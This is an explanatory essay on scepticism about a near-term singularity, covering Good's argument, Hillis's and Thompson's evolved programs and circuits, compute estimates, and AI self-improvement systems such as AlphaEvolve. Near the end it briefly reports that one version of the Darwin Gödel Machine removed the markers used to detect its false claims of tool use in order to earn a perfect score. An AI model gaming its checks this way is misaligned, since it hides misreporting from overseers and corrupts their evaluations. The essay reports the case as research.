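# Doubts about a near-term singularity, and the idea that people must first raise their own intelligence

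## The singularity claim and the different ways of doubting it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid transition to machines far more intelligent than humans. Most people who expect it think it will come through an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor, so capability rises ever faster. A British mathematician set out the idea in 1965, a science-fiction writer popularised the name in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2026 the leaders of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close. Many people disagree with them, for different reasons, and some who reject one part of the claim firmly believe the rest.

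### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, made the argument for a singularity in a few sentences. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The rest of the argument proceeds in steps, each of which relies on an assumption that Good did not prove.

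1. People build a machine that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual work. This assumes that such a machine is possible, and that people can produce it with the minds they have.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine is better at it than any person. This assumes that thinking is what holds machine design back. If the slow part is running experiments or making chips, a better thinker gains less.
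3. The machine therefore designs a machine better than itself. This assumes that there is room for improvement above the first machine, and that the first machine can do its makers' job better than they did.
4. The new machine does the same, and so does the next, until human intelligence is far behind. This assumes that each improvement opens the way to enough further improvement, and that the rounds do not get slower and slower.

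Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step, that a better designer than any human can design better machines than any human could, depends on how people made the first machine. If they made it through skill at design, a more skilled machine should be able to do better. If they found it through an enormous blind search, the machine's intelligence might help it much less in repeating that success. Good had skill in mind, since he wrote that building the machine would require understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He also offered a theory of how the brain physically holds memory and meaning.

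The fourth step can fail even when the others hold. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by some amount, the third improves on the second by half that amount, the fourth improves on the third by a quarter of it, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so self-improvement continues forever without an explosion. Whether the real process would level off or explode depends largely on the returns to research, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement in AI makes possible after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. It also depends on the generation time, which is the time between one system and its successor. If each round took twenty years of factory-building, steady gains would amount to ordinary progress.

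### What Vinge and Kurzweil meant

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats Good's explosion and the singularity as the same thing. The two writers who made the word "singularity" famous used it somewhat differently.

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, quoted Good with approval in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He kept Good's idea of a runaway growth in intelligence but argued that any creation of greater-than-human intelligence could start it. He listed four ways this might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that amplifying people would be easier than building a mind from nothing. He also emphasized the failure of prediction,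 which Good had not addressed. Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...", because people cannot work out in advance what minds cleverer than their own will do. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, as an opaque wall across the future they were trying to describe.

Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from that of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1950s, according to a colleague's paraphrase, von Neumann had talked of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought he had meant normal progress, only faster. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed, and he did not count that as a singularity.

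Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took up the word "singularity" in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), Kurzweil also expected AI to surpass humanity's collective intelligence, but he expected people to merge with it through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. His article *Reinventing humanity* describes the result as a world with "no distinction between the biological and the mechanical". In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he still describes thinking machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". Someone who finds Good's picture of machines leaving people behind absurd may therefore accept Kurzweil's, in which people advance with the machines.

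Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a vertical asymptote, where a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Good's argument does not require this, since an intelligence explosion that stopped at a thousand times human ability would still fit it.

### Four doubts that people run together

A person who says "I don't believe in the singularity" could mean several things, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

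The mildest doubt is about dates. Someone can accept every step of Good's argument and still think the first ultraintelligent machine is a century away. Good himself thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that mistake does not affect the rest of his argument.

Another doubt is whether anyone will design a mind, as opposed to growing one. Designed intelligence is built from parts whose purpose and operation its makers understand. Grown intelligence comes out of evolution, search or training, and its makers cannot explain its inner workings. A person may be sure that nobody will ever design a mind and still expect somebody to grow one soon. The distinction matters for Good's third step because a grown machine may have no special insight into designing its successor, though it might still run the same growing process faster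 than people can.

Another view is that people must first become smarter themselves, through genes, drugs, implants or better tools. It has two similar-sounding versions. In one, people *cannot* build a mind above their own level until they have raised that level. In the other, they can but *should not*, because they would be unable to control or even judge what they had made. A working superhuman machine would refute the first version but make the second more urgent.

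The most sweeping doubt is that no singularity will ever happen. Some who hold it reject Good's first step. Vinge mentions the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who both argued against thinking machines. Others don't dispute thinking machines but reject the runaway. The philosopher Thorstad takes this second position in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Following earlier work, he separates the claim into a quantity (here the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. He disputes the growth, calling the assumptions behind it scientifically implausible, so a machine as clever as a person, or somewhat cleverer, would not by itself prove him wrong. Vinge also imagined a future without a singularity, in which hardware becomes very powerful but then levels off because nobody has managed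 to automate the design work needed to improve it further, and no machine ever wakes up.

These doubts are partly linked. Anyone who thinks a singularity will never happen must also doubt that it will happen soon, and if people must first improve themselves, the date depends on how quickly they can do it. But a person can hold one of the milder doubts without holding the rest.

The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, who co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, which built some of the fastest computers of its day, at first believed that engineers could construct intelligence piece by piece. By the time he wrote *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, Hillis (1996) still thought this possible in principle, but he had given it up as a practical plan because he estimated it would take three hundred years. Engineers handle a complicated object by dividing it into parts, so one team would build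 a vision box and another a grammar box, and the teams would have to agree beforehand on how the boxes connect. Hillis saw every reason to believe that the brain cannot be divided so neatly. He proposed to evolve intelligent programs inside a computer instead. He had already evolved small programs, including a sorting program that worked better than any he could write by hand, though he could not explain how it worked.

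Hillis firmly believed that minds are too complicated to engineer, but he did not see this as a reason to doubt the singularity. "We're close to the singularity," he wrote, and he expected the great change within his readers' lifetimes. Nor did he ask people to become more intelligent first. He compared them to amoebas on the way to becoming multicellular animals, with no idea what they were creating.

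### Why the question is live in December 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay declaring that "the takeoff has started". He described scientists' use of AI tools to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, whether or not the process runs away. Altman was blunter in July 2026, when he told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January.

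Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, was more guarded. Kahn quotes his phrase "foothills of the singularity" from a Stanford podcast, but Hassabis had first used it on stage at Google's developer conference in May, according to *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026). In the Stanford transcript published by McDowell (2026), he says he means the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects in about 2030, give or take a year, and adds that a lot of work remains.

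Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told economists at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that "the singularity is here." He published the lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He used the term to mean AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace. One piece of his evidence was that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

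Clark quoted Vinge, but Clark's own definition is closer to von Neumann's because it emphasizes acceleration more than superhuman minds. Altman's singularity "happens bit by bit", and Hassabis uses the word for a period of history. None of them reported a machine that outdoes everyone at all intellectual work and designs its own successor. All three could be right by their own definitions even if Good's fourth step were false. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

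These people also have something to sell, and Hassabis suggested at Stanford that raising money might lie behind some of the industry's messages. But not everyone who profits from AI believes the claim. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, dismissed the talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. There are also results behind the talk. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. The papers addressed more than 370 unsolved problems, some of them famous.

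### How present AI models are trained

Nobody designed the model behind those papers in the way Good had in mind. A present-day AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Training software feeds the network text, much of it from the internet, and has it guess the next word or piece of a word. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right guess more likely. After trillions of guesses, the network can write fluently and has absorbed much of what the texts contain. Hassabis said at Stanford that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was the success of this method with language, which a system could learn from the internet alone, without acting in the world.

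In further training, people judge the model's answers, and the software adjusts the model's numbers to make the preferred answers more likely. The software also trains the model on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. When an attempt reaches the correct answer, training makes that kind of text more likely in future, as Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He credits this technique with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics, but doubts that skill at checkable tasks brings the other abilities a model would need to improve itself.

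Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the general shape of the network, but they do not write the model's skills. Even with every number in a finished model printed out, they may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

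## The view that intelligence will be grown before anyone can explain it

In *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter of a 1995 book, Hillis expected people to end up with thinking machines that they could not explain. He based this partly on his own trouble with complicated machines and partly on some small programs that he had evolved himself.

### Why Hillis gave up on engineering a mind

The Connection Machine, the computer Hillis became known for, had a few hundred billion active parts, and even its designers did not really understand how they all interacted. Hillis wrote that if engineers tried to build a mind box by box, the team building the vision box would soon want a separate box for depth perception. The depth-perception team would then want one box for judging depth from focus and another for judging it from the difference between the two eyes' views, and eventually tens of thousands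 of people would be building boxes.

This method works only if the boxes affect each other solely through the connections the teams have agreed on. The parts of living things interact across their apparent layers, and Hillis thought this was true of the brain too. His figure of three hundred years for the engineering route was a guess. He objected only to the method, and believed that a general-purpose computer could do everything the brain does.

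Arend Hintze, a researcher who evolves small digital brains, reached a similar view by a different route. In *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence* (2016), he argued that engineers can build only what they can define, and that nobody can define human-like thinking precisely enough. He did not expect brain science to supply a simple formula for it either, because the brain never had a simple modular plan.

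Both arguments leave open the possibility of a mind made of neatly separated parts, even if no animal has one. The brain's untidiness shows only that one route to intelligence is untidy. Hillis granted that engineering could succeed in principle, so his case depends on how well the alternative to engineering works.

### How Hillis evolved programs that sort

Hillis used evolution to produce programs that put lists in order, because a computer can easily score the results. In the most extreme runs, the computer generated a hundred million random sequences of instructions and ran them all. None could sort a list, but by luck one might put two words in the right order. The computer kept the best tenth and deleted the rest. It then paired the survivors and swapped chunks of code between them to make new programs. It added a few random changes, scored the new generation and repeated the process.

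Each generation took a few milliseconds, and after many thousands of them the resulting programs sorted perfectly. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalled that seeing every line of such programs did not help him explain them.

This did not worry him much, because he could test the programs. He pointed out that airline passengers already trust pilots, whose brains came from a similar process and work in ways nobody can explain. He said he had less confidence in the aeroplane than in the pilot, because a lot of very smart engineers had designed it.

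The experiment that he published in detail makes evolution look less effective than the chapter does. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks for lists of sixteen items. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps that each compare the items in two particular positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer steps are better, and mathematicians had been competing to shorten them since the early 1960s.

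Hillis ran a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. In each generation the computer scored the networks on a random sample of lists and let the better half breed. The best result had 65 steps, no shorter than the human design of 1962. The population tended to settle on a fairly good network that any small change would make worse. Most of the test lists had also become so easy that they couldn't distinguish good networks from better ones.

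He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of ten to twenty lists that scored a point for every list the network at the same location failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, the lists that exposed it multiplied, and networks with that weakness stopped doing well. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network now had 61 steps.

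| Network for sixteen items | Steps |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Evolved without parasites | 65 |
| Batcher, and separately Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Evolved with parasites | 61 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |

The evolved network was therefore better than most of the experts' designs, but it did not beat the best one, which was already two decades old. Hillis had also started every network with the same 32 steps that began most of the best known networks. If the winning network kept them, people had supplied about half of it.

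### A circuit that used effects no designer would plan for

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, applied the same idea to hardware and gave evolution no such head start. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his experiment on a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided none. He also allowed only a hundred cells, and many people thought the task could not be done. Each cell reacts within billionths of a second, while the waves take 0.1 to 1 millisecond to repeat.

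A string of 1,800 bits described the wiring. Thompson's computer started with fifty random strings, loaded each into the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next fifty. The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant five volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. Around generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and the waveforms that followed would have looked absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no faults. The run took two to three weeks, and he worked on something else in the meantime.

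He then froze cells one by one to find out which mattered. Only 32 did, and several of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing one of them made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Later analysis explained how most of the circuit turned its internal oscillations into a clean output, but not how it measured time. The circuit seemed to go completely quiet during each pulse, yet it responded correctly to the pulse's length a fraction of a microsecond after the pulse ended. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked.

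Like Hillis, Thompson said that in ordinary design, engineers break a system into parts they can understand separately and then restrict how the parts interact. Evolution needs no such restriction, so it can exploit effects that a designer would have to rule out.

The drawback is that the result may fit its training conditions too closely. Thompson's circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range over which it had evolved, but made errors outside it. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit scored about 7 per cent lower. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

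Both experiments support Hillis on one point, that a search can produce a working result that its maker cannot explain. But the tasks were tiny, and a machine could score every attempt quickly and exactly. Even so, Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the scoring gave no credit for very small improvements.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

A mind is far harder to evolve than a sorting program. But natural evolution, a blind process, did produce human intelligence, and several writers, including Chalmers, have taken this as a sign that clever engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) object in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that everyone who can ask how hard this was lives on a planet where it happened, whether evolution produces human-level intelligence on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Our own existence is therefore much weaker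 evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence was to evolve.

They looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as abilities that evolved separately in different animals. How much this evidence helps depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence. Even on the less favourable assumptions, they thought the evolutionary record rules out many ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, and so should make human-level AI seem somewhat more feasible.

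Computing power is another obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ arithmetic operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons must be. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Even another century of the usual improvement in chips would not close the gap.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total number of operations instead of the speed. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) She assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does the equivalent of about 10,000 operations a second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at once. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations a second.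 Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total comes to 10⁴¹ operations. The 2012 supercomputer would have needed more than twenty million times the age of the universe to perform that many.

In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, another part of the 2016 interview, Hillis admitted that he had been wrong about the necessary computing power by a factor of a million. He said that he now had access to millions of times more, but that he might be off by a factor of a million again. He was surprised that nobody had used the faster computers to try evolving an intelligence on a large scale.

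The amount of computation required would be a strong objection if the only way to grow a mind were to copy natural evolution in full, but a simulation could leave out a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. They could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

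Gradient training, the method behind today's models, saves more by changing how the search works. Evolution makes random changes and selects among them only by how well the whole creature does. Gradient training calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the model would have improved the answer, then adjusts them all slightly at once. In a model with a billion adjustable numbers, a single pass gives a direction for each one, while a trial in simulated evolution gives one score.

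Cotra had evidence that training needs far less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations to train. By her estimate, the animals of the distant past together performed that many in less than a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like creatures. She gave only a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would need roughly as much computation as evolution had used, and another 10 per cent that it would need more. Later language models are further evidence. In a guide to Cotra's report, the research group Epoch AI estimates that PaLM, a Google model of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, some seventeen orders of magnitude below her figure for evolution.

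Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that better algorithms have also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, compared with the factor of about 1.3 that Cotra had expected.

This comparison is a little unfair, because a language model learns from text written by people, and evolution had to produce the people first. Training takes so little computation partly because it starts from that text. The objection about the amount of computation still fails, since the text already exists and anyone can train on it. But it remains unclear how much computation training would need to go beyond what people already know how to do.

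### How well the prediction fits today's models

Hillis was right that intelligence would be grown before anyone could explain it, and people now use such AI systems every day. He was wrong about the method. As late as 2016 he thought evolution could produce far more intelligent behaviour than the techniques then in use, but those techniques led to the present models, with much more computing power and some new network designs. Hintze was wrong to doubt that getting better at a well-defined problem would lead to human-like thinking. Guessing the next word is about as well defined as a problem can be, and training on it gave models a broad range of abilities that nobody had specified.

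In a 1995 chapter, Hillis also described much of human thinking as a product of culture, and expected a thinking machine to need that culture too. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) tells a story about apes who copied each other's songs. The catchier songs spread, some became useful signals, and over time they grew into human knowledge and ways of reasoning, while the apes evolved bigger brains to hold them. Hillis offered this as a parable, not a theory, but it fits language models surprisingly well, since a network starts out random and becomes capable by absorbing human writing, much as the apes did by learning songs.

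Today's models are only partly grown, however. People design the chips and the training process, and only the network's numbers are grown. Hillis noticed this mixture in the Go-playing program of 2016, whose makers had adjusted the number of layers and examples and left the rest to learning. Engineers today understand quite well how to make a model, but rather poorly how the finished model works.

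Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke the model's activity into patterns that stand for recognisable things, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it", and traced how the patterns affect each other. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When writing a rhyming couplet, it picked out possible rhymes before it began the second line. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

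That is far more than Hillis could say about his sorting programs, but explaining a few short answers from a small model is much less than knowing how to build a better one by hand. Hillis doubted that anyone would ever understand a brain that well. He noted that biologists had mapped all of the few hundred nerve cells in one species of worm and still could not explain how its nervous system works. He suspected that some systems are too complicated for any explanation a person could follow.

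### Whether self-improvement needs self-understanding

Hillis still believed the singularity was close, because the route he expected did not require anyone to understand a mind. He wrote that evolved programs were already helping people make faster computers, which would run evolution faster, so the process was "feeding on itself".

The same premise can lead to the opposite conclusion. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a better designer than its makers, but if nobody designed it, its makers have no blueprint to give it. The machine can't find one by introspection either, just as people can't discover how their neurons work by thinking hard. It may be very clever and still not know which of its billions of numbers to change to improve itself. Hillis came close to this worry in his 1988 essay. He saw the appeal of building intelligence without first understanding it, but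 complained that emergence, the idea that a complex whole arises from simple parts, "offers neither guidance" on how to build such a system nor insight into why it would work.

The sceptical argument is right about improvement by design, in which someone who understands a machine finds a weak part, designs a better one and predicts the result. Nobody can do much of this with a trained network. But people can also improve a grown system by searching more or searching better, and they need to understand only the search. Hillis got from 65 steps to 61 by changing how he tested his networks, without studying them to find out what was wrong. Thompson's circuit adapted to a new part of the chip in a hundred generations, though he never knew how it kept time.

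AI companies work in much the same way. To make a better model, they change the data, the scoring or the network's layout, use more compute, and train again. An AI that took over this work would need to understand the training recipe, which people have written down as computer code and research papers, but not its own mind. In the Anthropic study, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but was wrong about how it had done so. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked about its method, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

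Two systems from 2025 tried this kind of improvement directly. One of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps a population of computer programs, as Hillis did, but a language model proposes the changes, where Hillis relied on random ones. Other software runs and scores each new program, and the best become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needed. It also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, this was a small case of an AI speeding up the training of its successors without any understanding of how its own network worked.

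A language model's suggestions are also much better than random ones. Hillis's runs went through as many as 300 million networks. ShinkaEvolve, a later system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, found a record-breaking way to pack circles into a square after trying only about 150 programs. The problems are too different for an exact comparison, but a search that starts from informed guesses clearly needs far fewer tries.

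The other system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, came from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia. Its name refers to a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the new system tests each change instead. It is a coding assistant that edits its own software, tries the new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Guided only by test scores, it raised its success rate on a set of real software bugs from 20 to 50 per cent.

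The Darwin Gödel Machine, though, improved the tools and instructions around its language model, which are readable code, and left the model itself unchanged. AlphaEvolve also worked on readable code. So far, evolutionary search has mostly improved the designed parts of AI systems, while the grown part, the language model, still comes from training.

The sceptics' best remaining point is that both systems also need a reliable score. Hillis could check a sixteen-item network completely with 65,536 test lists, because a network that sorts every possible list of zeros and ones will sort anything. Nobody has a test like that for scientific judgement, or for being wiser than every human. When the score is only a stand-in for what people want, a search may improve the score and nothing else. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers wanted it to stop falsely reporting that it had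 used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports.

A system that doesn't understand itself can therefore still improve itself, but at greater expense. A designer who understands a machine can sometimes design a much better one directly. A system that improves by search has to make many attempts, and each new generation of models needs another large training run. Greater intelligence would help the system choose which attempts to make, as the language models in these systems already do. Whether that would be enough for runaway improvement depends on how quickly attempts get cheaper compared with how quickly improvements get harder to find.

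## The view that people are not clever enough to design a mind above their own

Hillis wanted to get around the limits of human understanding by using a search to do what no designer could. Others suspect that nobody can get around those limits, because a mind cannot produce a mind greater than itself. They give several arguments for this, and a reply to one often does not answer the others.

### Whether a maker can put in more than it has

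The oldest argument comes from the philosopher René Descartes, who held in his *Meditations* of 1641 that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He used this principle to argue that God exists, because he had an idea of an infinite being and thought a finite mind like his could not have produced it unaided. If the principle also applies to machines, a machine gets its intelligence from its maker and cannot have more than the maker had.

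Ada Lovelace made a narrower claim in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He added that someone who taught a learning machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

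Programs have been outplaying their programmers for decades, and one beat the world backgammon champion in 1979. The causal principle can hold in such cases only if the "cause" includes more than the programmer. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied the brain as a control system, argued this in a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. According to an editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), his answer was that a machine that learns from experience has two designers, the person who built it and the environment that keeps sending it information.

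That preserves the principle, but it no longer works as an objection. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so the "cause" of its abilities is far richer than anything its engineers know. If the cause can include all of that writing, the principle doesn't imply that a machine can't be more intelligent than its maker.

### Whether a brain can understand a brain

Another argument rests on a saying, usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) extended this to machines, proposing as a law of AI that anything complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

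Dyson did not prove this, but another of his laws, which he credits to John von Neumann, is a reason to believe it. Under that law, a complex system is its own simplest description. A complete description of an organism is as complicated as the organism, and any shorter one leaves out something that affects its behaviour. If this is true of minds, a person would need room in their head for a second mind to hold a full description of one.

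People rarely need a full account, though. Doctors understand the heart well enough to repair it without following every cell, and no single engineer knows every part of an airliner. Anthropic's researchers found partial explanations of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests that at least some of what a trained network does can be described more briefly than the network itself. Nobody knows whether such explanations will cover enough of a mind to let people build a better one by hand.

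Even if Dyson's law is true, it limits only what people can understand. Dyson himself pointed out that people can build a brain that works without knowing how it works. He thought the law comforted those who believed that nobody could build superhuman machines without first having a theory of intelligence, and he wanted to take that comfort away. His argument therefore supports Hillis's expectations much better than it supports the idea that people can't make anything cleverer than themselves.

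### Whether being clever helps anyone get cleverer

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is a more cautious sceptic. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected machines with superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that they would improve themselves at a runaway pace, and thought people might have to "painfully" program much of the machines' ability themselves.

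Walsh saw no reason why machines should start to improve themselves once they pass human intelligence, the tipping point that singularity writers often assume. Human intelligence is one part of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and people vary, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. In an extract from his 2018 book *2062*, published by Scroll.in, he added that the tipping point is unlikely to lie below the human level, because people could then simulate a machine at that level and start the process today. If it lies far above the human level, people may not be clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

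Walsh's reason for ruling out a lower threshold assumes that people can already build any mind less intelligent than their own, which they couldn't do in 2018. Chalmers had noted in 2010 that a system well below the human level overall could begin the process if it could design better systems. The human level also matters because humans are the ones improving AI now. A machine that could do everything AI researchers do could at least continue their work at their pace. That doesn't guarantee a runaway, and Walsh is right that reaching human intelligence and starting an explosion are different events.

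Another argument, which Walsh considered one of the strongest against a singularity, is that being able to do a task is different from being able to get better at it. His example in *2062* is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe spoken Mandarin better than people do. Learning Mandarin did not improve its learning method, so it would take just as long to learn the language again. Every improvement to that method came from people thinking hard. Human beings are not much better at improving themselves. Scores on intelligence tests rose over the twentieth century, but slowly, and the usual explanations are better food, health care and access to school.

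The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang put the same doubt in terms of individual people in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay in The New Yorker in March 2021. None of the many very intelligent people knows how to become much more intelligent, and Chiang saw no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would know how either. The nearest thing he found to a self-improving program was a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers can write a compiler that produces faster programs and then have it translate itself, so that it runs faster too. But translating itself again gains nothing more, and further improvement requires a new idea from a programmer.

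Chiang accepted that improvements can lead to further improvements, but he thought that this happens in human civilisation as a whole, where people invent tools that help other people invent better ones. De Vries largely agreed on this point in *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang's essay. The AI researcher François Chollet has also argued that intelligence is mostly a product of civilisation.

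The comparison with individual people is weak because engineers can copy a piece of software, change one thing and test whether it thinks better, as often as their budget allows, and nobody can do this with their own brain. The compiler is a better comparison because it is software, and it does show that a program gains little from being applied to itself without new ideas. But unlike a compiler, a language model can propose changes to its own design, as AlphaEvolve did when it sped up part of Gemini's training. If improvement does need a civilisation, thousands of copies of a model that share their results might form something like one. Chiang's essay gives a good reason to doubt that a lone machine would improve itself by introspection, but few people now expect it to happen that way.

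### Von Neumann's threshold

All these arguments rest on an intuition that a made thing is inferior to its maker. John von Neumann took this intuition seriously in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it stamps out. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a full plan of the product as well as the equipment to build it, so complexity should fall with each generation. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complicated.

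Von Neumann's solution was a machine with separate parts for building and copying.

1. One part, the constructor, reads a coded plan and builds whatever the plan describes, out of components lying around.
2. A second part copies a plan without carrying it out.
3. A third part controls the order of events. It has the constructor build the machine in the plan, has the copier duplicate the plan, and puts the duplicate inside the new machine.
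4. Someone now gives the machine a plan of these three parts. It builds another constructor, copier and controller, and equips them with their own copy of the plan. The machine has reproduced itself.

The machine uses its plan once as instructions to follow and once as a string of symbols to copy, so the plan does not need to contain another plan, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in much the same way, though biologists worked that out only later.

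If the plan also describes some extra device, the offspring will have that device and pass it on, so the parent will have built something more complicated than itself. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equally complex machines and sometimes more complex ones. He did not say exactly where the threshold lies. He later worked out much of a self-reproducing machine in detail, on an endless grid of cells that could each be in any of 29 states.

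This refutes the idea that a general law makes every machine simpler than its maker. It doesn't show that the product will be more intelligent, since a machine can be more complicated without being cleverer. The constructor can carry out a better plan, but it has no way to find one. Either somebody has to write the plan, or random changes have to produce it and something has to select the good ones.

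### How a weak judge can get a strong answer

Ashby thought intelligence consisted entirely of selection. In his 1956 paper he noted that people with an IQ above 150 are scarce and that nobody scores above 200, so waiting for a genius to solve the world's economic problems was no use. He thought the Romans would have made the same mistake if they had bred stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine. He wanted an engine for the intellect that would take in a little intelligence and put out a lot.

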